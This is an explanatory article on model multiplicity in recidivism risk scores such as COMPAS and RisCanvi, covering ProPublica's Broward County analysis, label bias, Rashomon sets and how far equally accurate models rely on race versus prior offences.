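# Choosing among equally accurate risk scores: model multiplicity, sensitive attributes and the COMPAS case

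## Risk scores, the COMPAS case and the problem of many good models

A recidivism risk score estimates how likely a person is to offend again. Courts, jails, prisons and parole boards use such scores when they decide whom to release before trial, how to sentence, how closely to supervise a prisoner and whom to release early. Designers make a score by fitting a statistical model to the records of people whose later conduct they already know. Many different models usually perform about equally well on the same records, which researchers call model multiplicity. One model may rely on a person's criminal record, while another may rely partly on race or on facts correlated with race. Accuracy alone therefore does not determine which model someone building or buying a score should choose.

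### How a risk score is built

RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, is a typical risk score. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) describes how it was built. The inputs are 43 facts about each prisoner, including 20 that cannot change, such as the age at which the person first got into crime, and 23 that can, such as level of education. For prisoners released in the past, the designers also know whether the person went back to prison under a new sentence within five years. Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, gives each input a weight so that the resulting probabilities match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The software applies the same weights to new prisoners and uses fixed thresholds to classify their risk as low, medium or high. Prison staff draw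 on that level in their evaluations, which judges consider when a prisoner asks for parole.

A risk score depends on the past cases used to build it. One pretrial scale in COMPAS, an American family of risk scores, is based on data from 2,831 felony defendants in a single Michigan county, according to Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019). A court elsewhere that adopts such a scale assumes that its own defendants resemble those.

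The choice of recorded outcome matters just as much, because databases record arrests, convictions and prison admissions rather than reoffending itself, and the rates differ widely. Of the people who left Wisconsin's prisons in fiscal year 2021, 52.8 percent were rearrested within three years, 36.7 percent were reconvicted and 33.1 percent returned to prison, according to the Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *Becky Young Recidivism Reduction Annual Report* (2025). Each of these figures is a base rate, the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome occurs. Singh and Castillo object to scores that use rearrest as the outcome because a court has not scrutinized the arrest and because arrest rates often differ between demographic groups. A model that predicted arrests perfectly would reproduce any unevenness in policing.

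### COMPAS and its present use

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) was developed by the private company Northpointe, now called Equivant. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) describes what the company's documentation discloses. Northpointe collects 137 variables through a questionnaire and condenses them into subscales such as "criminal involvement", "substance abuse" and "vocational/educational". A formula then multiplies each subscale by a weight and adds two terms for age. For the risk of violent reoffending, the formula uses current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of noncompliance (with probation, for instance) and the vocational and educational subscale. Race is not an input. Both age terms have a negative sign, so the score is higher for people who are younger or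 were younger at their first arrest.

The weights are a trade secret, and so is much of the method for calculating subscales from the questionnaire. The documentation lists which questions are used for each subscale but not how they are used. The software converts the raw result into a score from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a local reference population, so an 8 is a rank within that population rather than a probability.

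COMPAS is still in use, though more at some stages of the justice system than others. Severson (2026), in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, says that hundreds of American jurisdictions use it, citing sources from 2009 and 2019. More recent evidence comes from individual agencies. Staff of the Wisconsin Department of Corrections completed 29,181 COMPAS assessments in the year to June 2025, and the resulting risk levels help decide a person's place in treatment programmes, level of supervision and the response to a violation. The New Mexico jail that Severson studied uses COMPAS to assign people to security levels within 72 hours of admission.

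New York's parole board also has to consider the score and explain a decision that departs from it, but it can still deny parole to a prisoner with a low score. *In re Copeland v. Towns*, reported on FindLaw, concerns a prisoner with low COMPAS scores who was denied parole in 2022. An administrative appeal overturned the denial because the board had not explained why it departed from those scores. A new panel considered the low score and denied parole again, and an appeals court upheld that decision on 31 December 2025.

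Other tools now seem to dominate pretrial risk assessment, the setting in which COMPAS became famous. *National Tools*, an undated comparison of pretrial instruments, lists COMPAS in at least 11 counties and a rival, the Public Safety Assessment, in five states and 59 counties. In Florida, 22 of the 33 pretrial programmes that answered a state survey used a risk tool in 2024. *County Pretrial Release Programs* (2025), by the Florida Legislature's research office, OPPAGA, names nine of the ten tools in use, and COMPAS is not one of the nine.

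### The Broward County data

Most research on COMPAS goes back to one Florida county and one article, *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), which the American investigative newsroom ProPublica published in May 2016. The article opened with two arrests for petty theft. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with four juvenile misdemeanours, had taken a child's bicycle and scooter. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old with armed robbery convictions, had shoplifted tools. COMPAS gave Borden an 8 and Prater a 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse.

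Two cases prove little about a score, and the article relies mainly on a larger dataset. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how the reporters assembled it. Through a public records request to the Broward County Sheriff's Office, they obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 assessed before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to court and jail records running to April 2016. In a random check of 400 cases, they found matching errors in 3.75 percent. They counted a person as a recidivist after a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. This follows Northpointe's guide, which defines the outcome the score predicts as a new offence within two years.

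COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. For its main comparison, ProPublica merged medium and high into one "higher risk" label and counted two kinds of mistake. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders labeled higher risk, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders labeled low risk. The table gives the counts for the two largest groups among the 7,214 people in this part of the analysis.

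| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the comparison | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested within two years (base rate) | 1,901 (51.4%) | 966 (39.4%) |
| False positives, out of those not rearrested | 805 of 1,795 (44.85%) | 349 of 1,488 (23.45%) |
| False negatives, out of those rearrested | 532 of 1,901 (27.99%) | 461 of 966 (47.72%) |
| Rearrested, out of those labelled higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

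Black defendants who were not rearrested were thus almost twice as likely as white defendants who were not rearrested to be labeled higher risk. Among defendants who were rearrested, white defendants were much more likely to have been labeled low risk. The pattern held when the reporters stopped merging the medium and high bands and counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk. The false positive rate for Black defendants was then three times that for white defendants.

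Northpointe answered that a score is fair if the same label means about the same chance of rearrest in both groups, and the last row of the table shows that COMPAS comes close to this. It attributed the gap in error rates to the groups' different base rates. The arithmetic is sound, because an imperfect score generally cannot meet Northpointe's standard and also have equal error rates when base rates differ. But the arithmetic does not determine which standard a court should care about.

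The base rates need some caution, because *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how the reporters built the two-year file. They dropped people without a new arrest whom they could not follow for two full years, but kept people with a new arrest whom the county had screened just as late. Correcting this lowers the overall two-year rearrest rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. It hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so the central finding holds, but any study that uses the file’s uncorrected share of recidivists repeats the error.

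*Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, by Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, compared more than ten thousand Broward County court records from before and after the county adopted COMPAS. After adoption, people with low scores were much less likely to be sentenced to confinement than comparable people had been before, and people with high scores were much more likely. Confinement fell for both Black and white defendants, but the gap between them widened because their scores differed. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes in the courts over the same years, but it suggests that judges using a different score, which rated different people as high risk, would have jailed different people.

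### What accuracy leaves out

Saying that two scores are equally accurate requires a measure of error. Loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's predictions are on a dataset, and the simplest kind is the share of wrong labels. In the Broward comparison, COMPAS mislabelled 2,498 of 7,214 people, a loss of 0.346, so about 65 percent of its labels were right. ProPublica's figure of 61 percent is instead the share of people labelled higher risk who were rearrested. Such measures are commonly confused, and some agencies do not explain theirs. Michigan's corrections department planned to start testing a new prisoner classification system on 1 December 2026 and expects its predictions of violence to be about 30 percent more accurate. Cartwright (2026) notes in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* that the public announcement does not explain how the department arrived at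 that figure.

This simple kind of loss counts every mistake the same, regardless of whom it affects. That is a serious omission when a sensitive attribute is involved, meaning a characteristic such as race or sex on which a decision should not rest. Deleting the attribute from the inputs does not remove it from the predictions, because other inputs may be proxies, which are permitted inputs that carry information about a sensitive attribute because they are correlated with it. The COMPAS questionnaire asks how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. Rudin and colleagues regard that question as a direct proxy for socioeconomic status, and where income and race are correlated, it also carries some information about race. Even the number of prior arrests, which most people would accept as a legitimate input, can be a partial proxy if police arrest one group more readily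 than another for the same conduct.

### The Rashomon effect

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman gave model multiplicity its best-known name, the Rashomon effect. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. Breiman used it to describe models that fit the data about equally well but imply different explanations of what drives the outcome.

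A designer who wanted a short score based on five of RisCanvi's 43 inputs would have 962,598 possible selections, before setting any weights. Many of the inputs overlap, so one can replace another with little loss of accuracy, and human behavior is unpredictable enough that even the best selection makes many mistakes. Many other selections will therefore be nearly as accurate.

Recidivism research supports this. Rudin and colleagues cite work on several datasets, including Broward's, in which models using little more than age and the number of past crimes predicted recidivism as accurately as complicated machine-learning models. A judge could memorise some of the simpler models and work out the score without a calculator.

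Two equally accurate risk scores can label the same person differently. Suppose an agency tests two scores on the same 1,000 defendants. Score A labels defendants of any race higher risk if they have three or more prior offences. Score B sets the threshold at two for Black defendants and four for white defendants. The labels differ only for Black defendants with exactly two priors and white defendants with exactly three. Suppose there are 60 such Black defendants and 40 such white defendants, and police later rearrest half of each group. Score A labels the 60 Black defendants low risk, which is correct for 30, and the 40 white defendants higher risk, which is correct for 20. Score B reverses all 100 labels and is also correct for 50, so the two scores have exactly the same loss.

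Yet a Black man with two prior offences is low risk under Score A and higher risk under Score B, and a judge cannot choose between the labels on accuracy. The choice of score also changes who is wrongly flagged. Among the disputed cases, Score A wrongly flags 20 white defendants, while Score B wrongly flags 30 Black defendants. Few designers would write a rule as blunt as Score B, but a model with a strong enough proxy for race could behave in much the same way without using race as an input.

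### Two questions about reliance

The Broward file holds a COMPAS score and a record of rearrest for each person, so it allows two inquiries that are easy to confuse. In one, a researcher fits models to the rearrests and asks what a model that predicts reoffending relies on, and whether it needs race or only age and prior offences. Because the researcher built these models, anyone with the file can inspect them and check.

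Alternatively, the researcher can fit models to the COMPAS scores to investigate what the scores rely on. The actual formula is unavailable, and the data file lacks many of its inputs. Rudin and colleagues could compute all four items of the criminal involvement subscale, but none of the twelve vocational and educational items or the ten on substance abuse. If the missing answers are correlated with race or age, their effect will appear in a model of the scores as an effect of race or age. This problem underlies the dispute over ProPublica's further claim, based on a regression, that Black defendants received higher scores even after adjustment for their records.

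COMPAS could rely on a proxy for race even if race adds nothing to a good forecast of rearrest, so evidence about what COMPAS uses does not settle what accurate prediction requires, or the reverse. A defendant contesting a COMPAS score needs the evidence about COMPAS. An agency about to commission a new score has more use for the evidence about accurate prediction, because it can still choose a different model.

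## Deciding which models count as equally accurate

An agency that can still choose its model needs a rule for deciding which candidates are about as accurate as the best. Researchers draw the line with a Rashomon set, which contains all models of a chosen kind whose loss is within a stated tolerance of the best one's. Write L(h) for the loss of a model h on a dataset, h* for the model with the lowest loss, and ε for the tolerance. Then h belongs to the set if

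L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, use this additive form. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, use a relative one,

L(h) ≤ (1 + ε)L(h*),

where ε is a fraction of the best loss. The same ε can therefore mean quite different things. Suppose the best available model for Broward County made as many mistakes as COMPAS did, 2,498 among 7,214 people. An additive tolerance of 0.01 admits models with up to 72 further mistakes, while a relative tolerance of 0.01 admits models with up to 24.

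Fisher and colleagues also allow the benchmark to be any reference model that the analyst fixes in advance, such as the decision rule already in use. The analyst then doesn't have to identify the best model, which nobody knows for certain. This suits an agency replacing an old score, but if the reference model is poor, many poor candidates will qualify.

### Loss, model class, tolerance and data

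Four choices fix the set, and an analyst can enlarge or shrink it with any of them.

The choice of loss can reverse which models count as equally accurate. For people released from Catalan prisons in 2019, Singh and Castillo measured an accuracy of 71.5 percent for RisCanvi. A points system with whole-number weights, which they built themselves, reached 64.6 percent, and CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, reached 63.6 percent. But only 29 percent of these people returned to prison under a new sentence, so a rule that called everybody low risk would have been right 71 percent of the time. RisCanvi came close to such a rule, missing 84 percent of the recidivists. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of recidivists and the share of non-recidivists whom a model labels correctly. On that measure RisCanvi scored 55.3 percent, the points system 70.0 and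 CatBoost 70.7. If models within two points of the best count as equally accurate, only RisCanvi qualifies under plain accuracy, while the points system and CatBoost qualify under balanced accuracy.

An analyst can also require models to perform similarly on several measures at once. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) uses a definition of this kind, with a separate threshold for each measure, so adding a measure can shrink the set of qualifying models but not enlarge it.

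A decision tree is a flowchart of questions that ends in "leaves", each carrying a label. Work on decision trees usually favors simpler trees by adding a penalty to the loss for every leaf. If the penalty is 0.02, an extra leaf has to correct the labels of 2 percent of all people to offset it. Of two trees with the same accuracy, one can therefore meet the cutoff on the loss while the other misses it because it has more leaves.

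The model class is the kind of model the analyst is willing to consider. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained seven kinds of model on credit records from the scoring company FICO. Six of them had test accuracies between 72.0 and 73.8 percent, although they ranged from logistic regression to an eight-layer neural network. An analyst who considers only one kind leaves out the others, however accurate they are.

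Even the way inputs are coded changes which models are in the class. Most programs that list decision trees accept only yes-or-no inputs, so someone has to turn age into questions such as "under 25?". Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *ArborEnum*, tested what this leaves out by starting with few cut points and gradually adding more. As they did, the sets of good trees grew, and some came to include inputs that no good tree had used before. The number of people with conflicting predictions kept changing after the list of inputs had stopped changing. Singh and Castillo narrowed their class on purpose by allowing only weights under which progress in rehabilitation can never raise a prisoner's score.

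The tolerance has the largest effect on the size of the set. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) gives the set's size as B^N, where N is the number of people and B rises from 1 to 2 as the tolerance grows. This counts every way of labelling the N people that keeps the error within the tolerance, whether or not a simple model could produce it. With 1,000 people, a rise in B from 1.05 to 1.10 multiplies the count by about 10^20. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, point out that users rarely know the right tolerance in advance. They may get billions of trees if they set it too high and hardly any if they set it too low.

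No formula determines how much accuracy an agency should give up for other goals. In the Broward example, an additive tolerance of 0.01 allows up to 72 more mistaken labels. Someone has to decide whether that is acceptable, preferably on the record and before seeing the candidate models.

Models that are equally accurate on one set of records may not be on another. CatBoost was 2.5 percentage points more accurate than Singh and Castillo's points system on the training records, but one point less accurate on the 2019 releases. A two-point tolerance would therefore exclude the points system on the training records and include it on the later ones. The two sets have very different recidivism rates, about 55 percent in the training records and 29 percent among people released in 2019.

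Smaller changes to a file also matter, and for decision trees Xin and colleagues prove what tolerance is enough to account for them. If an analyst removes k of n people, the best tree for the reduced file is certain to be in the original set when the relative tolerance is at least 2k/(nL), where L is the best loss on the full file. With a loss of 0.35, this guarantee requires a tolerance of about 6 percent if 1 percent of people are removed. ProPublica found matching errors in 3.75 percent of the Broward cases it checked, and removing that share of people would raise the required tolerance to about 21 percent.

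### When a test cannot rank two models

An agency wants a model that is accurate for the people it will assess in future, but it can only test models on a limited number of past cases. Suppose it tests two models on 1,000 people, and the models disagree about 170 of them. Since the labels are yes or no, exactly one model is right about each of the 170. If model A is right about 90 and model B about the other 80, A is right about 10 more people, so its accuracy is one percentage point higher.

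The standard error measures how much this gap would typically vary from one sample of 1,000 people to another. Its formula is √((d − g²)/n), where d is the share of people on whom the models disagree, g is the gap in accuracy and n is the number of people. Here it is √((0.17 − 0.0001)/1,000), or about 1.3 points. The 95 percent confidence interval for A's lead runs from about −1.6 to +3.6 points, so the test doesn't show which model is more accurate. The agency would need about 6,500 cases for the interval around a one-point lead to exclude zero.

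The calculation accounts for the fact that both models were tested on the same people. If an analyst treated the two accuracy figures, each about 65 percent, as coming from different samples, the standard error would be 2.1 points, and the analyst would count more models as equally accurate than the evidence supports.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, use sampling error to set the tolerance instead of what they call ad hoc thresholds such as 1 percent. They trained 1,000 neural networks to read medical images, 50 for each combination of image type and network design. The networks in each group of 50 differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. For each group, the researchers calculated how far accuracy could fall below that of the best network before a statistical test would reject the hypothesis that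 the two networks had equal error rates. Accuracy varied by as much as 16 percent in one group, yet only two of the 1,000 networks were distinguishable from the best in their group. Networks that did well on the validation data, which developers use to pick a model, often did worse on the test data.

This method bases the tolerance on evidence, but it gives vendors a reason to test fewer cases, because a smaller test widens the tolerance. With few enough cases, almost any two models count as equal. Failing to find a difference does not show that the difference is small. An agency can guard against this by also requiring the confidence interval to exclude gaps larger than the agency would accept. In the example with 1,000 people, the interval reaches 3.6 points, so an agency willing to give up at most two points of accuracy could not yet treat model B as equal to model A.

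The same uncertainty affects the whole set of models. Fisher and colleagues distinguish models that are within ε for the population from those that are within ε in the sample. They widen the sample tolerance by 2B√(ln(3/δ)/(2n)) so that a model within ε for the population is unlikely to be excluded by chance. δ is the accepted risk of error, and B is the largest possible difference between a model's loss on one person and the reference model's, which is 1 for yes-or-no labels. At a 5 percent risk, the addition is 9 percentage points for 1,000 people and 3.4 for the 7,214 in Broward. Fisher and colleagues concede that guarantees of this kind are too wide to be practical.

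Retaining every good model at once requires more added tolerance than retaining a single one, because any of them could score badly on the sample by chance. A theorem in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) covers sets defined by a fixed level of loss. For a loss between 0 and 1 and no penalty for complexity, the chance of missing at least one of C good models is at most C·exp(−2nt²), where n is the sample size and t is the added tolerance. With a trillion good models and the Broward sample, an added tolerance of 4.6 percentage points keeps that chance to at most 5 percent.

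### Finding the models in the set

The definition doesn't list the models that meet it. With only 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are about 8.4 × 10^18 possible decision trees with at most four questions in a row. Xin and colleagues wrote TreeFARMS, the first program that lists every tree whose loss is within the limit. It builds trees piece by piece and calculates the loss each unfinished tree would have if its unfinished branches made as few mistakes as the data allow. If that loss is over the limit, every finished version would be over it too, so the program discards the tree and everything that could grow from it.

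On the Broward data, which machine-learning papers usually call the COMPAS dataset, this method produced about 10^12 trees. Xin and colleagues set a penalty of 0.005 per leaf and a generous relative tolerance of 15 percent. With a best loss near 0.35, that tolerance would allow about five extra points of penalized loss. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues display a COMPAS set with only 1,365 trees. A count of good models for Broward means little without the settings used to produce it. The count can also exaggerate the real variety, because many trees use different questions but give everyone the same labels, as *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) notes.

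Recent programs have made such lists much faster to produce. Arslan and colleagues' program produces trees from best to worst, so a user can ask for the best 10,000 without guessing a tolerance. PRAXIS, introduced in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026), saves more time by accepting a small risk of missing trees. At each possible question, it quickly completes the branches with good but not necessarily optimal subtrees, and it drops the question if the result exceeds the limit. On a COMPAS file with 4,966 people and 44 yes-or-no inputs, PRAXIS took 0.09 seconds, against 7 seconds for Arslan and colleagues' program and 65 for TreeFARMS. It found every tree in the COMPAS set and, on average, at least 98 percent of the trees in every other set that the researchers could check.

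ArborEnum, released in August 2026, is the first program to list all good trees exactly while using the order in numerical inputs such as age. The exact list took about 72 hours for one dataset on customer turnover, and a credit dataset exceeded the time or memory limit. A faster, approximate version recovered at least 94.5 percent of the trees on average in every dataset tested. So for a dataset of Broward's size, computing time and memory are no longer good reasons to consider only one tree. But even a complete list of trees leaves out other kinds of model, such as logistic regressions and neural networks.

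When a set is too large to store, it can be sampled instead. Xin and colleagues can draw trees evenly from the compact structure in which TreeFARMS keeps its results. The sample represents the set fairly but may miss rare members. Sampling without such a structure works much worse. On Monk2, a small benchmark, a standard statistical method for generating plausible trees found 488 distinct trees in 46 seconds, while TreeFARMS found 10^8. Xin and colleagues conclude that the obvious shortcuts find "at best a tiny sliver" of the set.

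Integer programming searches directly for a model with a particular property, without listing the whole set. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, recommends this for finding the extremes of a set, because full lists quickly become unmanageable. Singh and Castillo used it for the Catalan data. The solver chooses each weight from thirteen values ranging from 0 to 100. It first looks for the weights with the lowest balanced loss. The researchers then cap the loss at that level plus a tolerance of 0.01 to 0.05, and the solver looks for the model within the cap that has the smallest differences in error rates between groups.

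Singh and Castillo gave the solver four hours for each of ten initial searches and two hours for each later one, and it never proved that it had found the best answer. If a better model exists than the one the solver started from, the cap is too high, and the true tolerance is wider than the stated one. The models found also depend on what the analyst searches for. At the smallest tolerance, Singh and Castillo kept 78 models, all chosen for small differences between groups, so they are not a representative sample of accurate models.

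The easiest method, and often the only practical one for large neural networks, is to train the same kind of model repeatedly with different random seeds or subsets of the data. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, instead run several algorithms and treat the results as their collection of good models. Retraining finds only the models that a training procedure tends to reach. Heile and colleagues reran a fast tree-building algorithm on resampled data for as long as PRAXIS ran. On four large datasets, the resulting trees included none or only a small fraction of the set that PRAXIS found. Even if 50 retrained models agree about a defendant, another equally accurate model may disagree.

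### Why noisy outcomes produce large sets

Rearrest depends on many factors missing from the data, so people with identical records often have different outcomes. Suppose 5 percent of the people in a dataset are 25 years old with two prior offences, and 45 percent of them are rearrested. A model that labels them all low risk is wrong about 45 percent of them, and one that labels them all higher risk is wrong about 55 percent. Switching the label from low to higher risk lowers overall accuracy by 10 percent of 5 percent, or half a point, so both models fall within a one-point tolerance. If only 5 percent of the group were rearrested, switching would lower accuracy by 4.5 points, and the second model would fall outside the tolerance.

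A few of these near-ties can produce many models with almost the same accuracy. If a file has ten groups whose labels can each be switched with a loss of a tenth of a point in accuracy, a model with any combination of those labels switched stays within one point of the best. That gives 1,024 different sets of labels.

Semenova and colleagues describe a less direct route in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023). Noise makes a model's measured loss vary more from sample to sample, which makes it easier to fit accidents of the training data. Analysts notice that their complicated models do badly on new cases and switch to a simpler class, where a larger share of the models (the Rashomon ratio) performs close to the best. Semenova and colleagues prove that random noise in the inputs raises this ratio for ridge regression, a standard method that keeps weights small.

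The theory fits recidivism data well, but one of its steps relies on what analysts usually do and isn't mathematically necessary, and the proof for ridge regression covers noisy inputs, not noisy outcomes. A set of models that count as equally accurate can also be very large and still be a tiny fraction of its model class. Heile and colleagues cite earlier work in which sets allowing five extra points of error made up about 10^-37 percent of all the models considered. An agency can therefore expect that many good alternatives exist, but not that it will find them by chance.

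### Equally accurate about recorded outcomes

The main objection to this approach is that the loss compares predictions with the outcomes officials recorded. Under standard theory, equally complex models in the set should do equally well on new cases, so an agency should be able to pick any of them. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues note that this assumes the new cases resemble the old ones. It also assumes that the recorded outcome is the one the agency cares about.

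Label bias means that the record misstates the outcome more often for some people than for others. Suppose two models disagree only about 100 people in a heavily policed neighbourhood and 100 in a lightly policed one, and police later rearrest 40 people in each group. Model A labels the first group higher risk and the second low risk, so according to the record it is right about 40 people in the first group and 60 in the second. Model B does the reverse and is right about 60 in the first and 40 in the second, so each model is right about 100 of the 200 people.

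Suppose that everyone arrested had reoffended, but that police caught 80 percent of the reoffenders in the first neighbourhood and half of those in the second. Then 50 people reoffended in the first and 80 in the second. Model A is right about 70 people (50 in the first neighbourhood and 20 in the second), and Model B about 130 (50 and 80). Among 1,000 defendants, the two models are equally accurate about arrests but differ by six percentage points in accuracy about actual offending, and the arrest data would not reveal the difference. Wrongful arrests can distort the comparison in the same way.

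A stricter outcome helps only partly. Singh and Castillo use a new prison sentence as the outcome, but courts are slow, so some people return to prison for a crime they committed before their first term. With researchers at the Catalan justice department, they wrote rules to exclude these cases and revised the rules until the labels matched the researchers' own. The labels follow the legal definition, but they still leave out every crime that never led to a sentence.

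Selective labels are a separate problem, in which some people's outcomes are missing altogether. A defendant who stays in jail until trial has no chance to reoffend in the community, so nobody learns whether the person would have. Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants, and two models make equally many mistakes about those 700. Model C labels the 300 detained people higher risk, Model D labels them low risk, and the recorded outcomes can't show which model is right about more of them. If 60 percent of the detained people would have reoffended after release, C is right about 60 more people than D, but if 30 percent would have, D is right about 120 more than C.

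An analyst might estimate the missing outcomes from released people with similar records, but detained and released people with the same record may pose different risks. Judges also respond to things the file omits, such as a credible threat or a relative who offers a place to stay. Coston and colleagues' method for comparing models despite missing outcomes also requires assumptions about the people who were never released.

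Delay causes a milder version of the problem. When Singh and Castillo trained their models, they could identify recidivists among people released between 2015 and 2018, but they could not yet confirm who would stay out of prison for the full five years. They included the known recidivists and left out everyone else from those years, so recidivists make up a large share of their training data. They report that the alternatives they tried were less accurate.

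These problems are just as serious for an agency that buys the most accurate model, since it relies on the same records. But they weaken any claim that choosing another model within the set does not reduce public safety. An agency can test that claim by checking whether the models remain equally accurate when it measures rearrest, reconviction and return to prison separately. Equal accuracy on all three is better evidence than equal accuracy on one, although all three records begin with the police and none covers the people whom judges kept in jail.

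## Measuring how far a model relies on race and on prior offences

Models that count as equally accurate can rely on different facts about a person. An agency choosing among them will want to know how much each one depends on race and how much on prior offences. The standard way to measure a model's reliance on an input is to shuffle that input's values among the people in the data and see how much worse the predictions become.

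### Scrambling one input

Suppose a model mislabels 350 of 1,000 defendants. An analyst shuffles the column of prior offences so that each defendant receives somebody else's number, changes nothing else and runs the same model again. The column still contains the same numbers, but they no longer give any information about the defendant in that row. If the model now mislabels 420 defendants, its loss has risen from 0.35 to 0.42.

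Model reliance is the ratio of the two losses, here 1.2. Fisher and colleagues define it for a model f as

MR(f) = (loss of f with the input scrambled) / (loss of f on the original data).

A ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on the input, and a ratio of 2 means scrambling the input doubles the loss. The ratio is below 1 when a model uses an input the wrong way round, for example by treating a steady job as a sign of high risk when employed people have fewer rearrests. Some studies instead report the difference between the two losses, which is 0.07 here.

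The result of a single shuffle depends partly on chance, so Fisher and colleagues average over every way of giving one person's value to another. For the 7,214 people in the Broward file, there are about 52 million such pairings. When averaging over all of them takes too long, they split the file in half and swap values between the halves.

A more familiar test is to delete the input, fit a new model and compare the two models' losses. Fisher and colleagues point out that this does not measure how much either model relies on the input. If other inputs can stand in for race, a model fitted without race will be about as accurate as the original, even if the original gave race a large weight. The test is useful to an agency that wants to know whether it needs race at all, but not to a defendant who needs to know how the model behind an existing score used race.

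### From one model to the whole set

Another model in the Rashomon set may have quite a different ratio for the same input. Fisher and colleagues define model class reliance as the lowest and highest reliance found among all models f in the set:

[min MR(f), max MR(f)].

If the highest value for race is close to 1, no good model relies much on race, and the agency can drop race from any of them with little loss of accuracy. If the lowest value is well above 1, every good model of that kind relies heavily on race. If the range starts at 1 and extends well beyond it, the agency's choice of model determines how much the predictions depend on race.

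A range covers one input at a time, so it doesn't show whether a model that ignores race has to rely more on prior offences. Dong and Rudin (2020), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, therefore record each model's reliance on all inputs together. With six inputs, a model's reliance is a list of six ratios, or a point in six-dimensional space, and the points for all the good models form a variable importance cloud. They plot the cloud two inputs at a time. If the outer edge of a plot slopes downward, then among the models along that edge, those that rely less on one input rely more on the other.

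### A worked example with two inputs

For linear models judged by squared error, a formula can replace the shuffling. Take a model that predicts the outcome Y as β1X1 + β2X2, where every variable has an average of zero. Multiplying out the squared error produces two terms that depend on how an input Xj varies together with something else. One is −2Cov(Y, Xj)βj, which lowers the loss when the model uses a real link between the input and the outcome. The other is 2βjβkCov(Xj, Xk), which comes from the overlap between the two inputs. Scrambling Xj sets both covariances to zero and leaves the rest of the loss unchanged, so the loss rises by

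reliance on j = 2Cov(Y, Xj)βj − 2βjβkCov(Xj, Xk).

This is the difference form, and dividing it by the original loss and adding 1 gives the ratio. Dong and Rudin prove the formula for any number of inputs. They also show that reliance, unlike a weight, stays the same when an analyst changes an input's units, such as from years to months.

In an invented population, X1 is race, coded +1 for half of the people and −1 for the other half, and X2 is the number of prior offences. All variables have a variance of 1. The outcome has a covariance of 0.3 with race and 0.4 with priors, and race and priors have a covariance of 0.6. The table compares the most accurate linear model, Model B, with two others.

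| | Model A | Model B (best) | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on race | 0 | 0.094 | 0.2 |
| Weight on priors | 0.4 | 0.344 | 0.25 |
| Loss | 0.840 | 0.834 | 0.8425 |
| Reliance on race | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.07 |
| Reliance on priors | 1.38 | 1.28 | 1.17 |
| Gap between the groups' mean scores | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

For Model C's reliance on race, the formula gives 2 × 0.3 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.06. Scrambling race would raise the model's loss from 0.8425 to 0.9025, a ratio of 1.07. Model A gives race no weight, so its ratio for race is exactly 1, but its ratio for priors is much higher than Model C's. A relative tolerance of 1 percent puts the cutoff at a loss of 0.8427, and all three models qualify.

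Across all linear models within that cutoff, reliance on race ranges from about 1.00 to 1.07 and reliance on priors from about 1.16 to 1.43. An accurate linear model therefore needs priors but not race. The model that relies most on race has a ratio of only about 1.16 for priors, and the model that relies most on priors gives race almost no weight.

Deleting an input and refitting the model gives different results from scrambling that input. The best model without race is Model A, whose loss is 0.7 percent above Model B's. The best model without priors has a loss of 0.91, which is 9 percent above Model B's, while scrambling priors in Model B raises its loss by 28 percent. Scrambling raises the loss more because the model still uses the priors in the same way, although they now belong to other people. With priors scrambled, Model A's loss is 1.16, which is worse than the loss of 1 from giving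 everybody the average score. Model A's ratio of 1.38 therefore does not mean that 38 percent of its accuracy comes from priors.

Model A's scores are still correlated with race, even though its ratio for race is 1.00. A covariance of 0.6 between race and priors means that the groups' average priors are 0.6 and −0.6, a difference of 1.2. Model A multiplies this by its weight of 0.4 on priors, so the groups' average scores differ by 0.48. Model C's gap is 0.70, with 0.40 coming directly from race and 0.30 from priors. Switching from Model C to Model A removes less than a third of the gap, but it ensures that two people with the same number of priors always get the same score. Under Model C, their scores differ by 0.40 if they belong to different groups.

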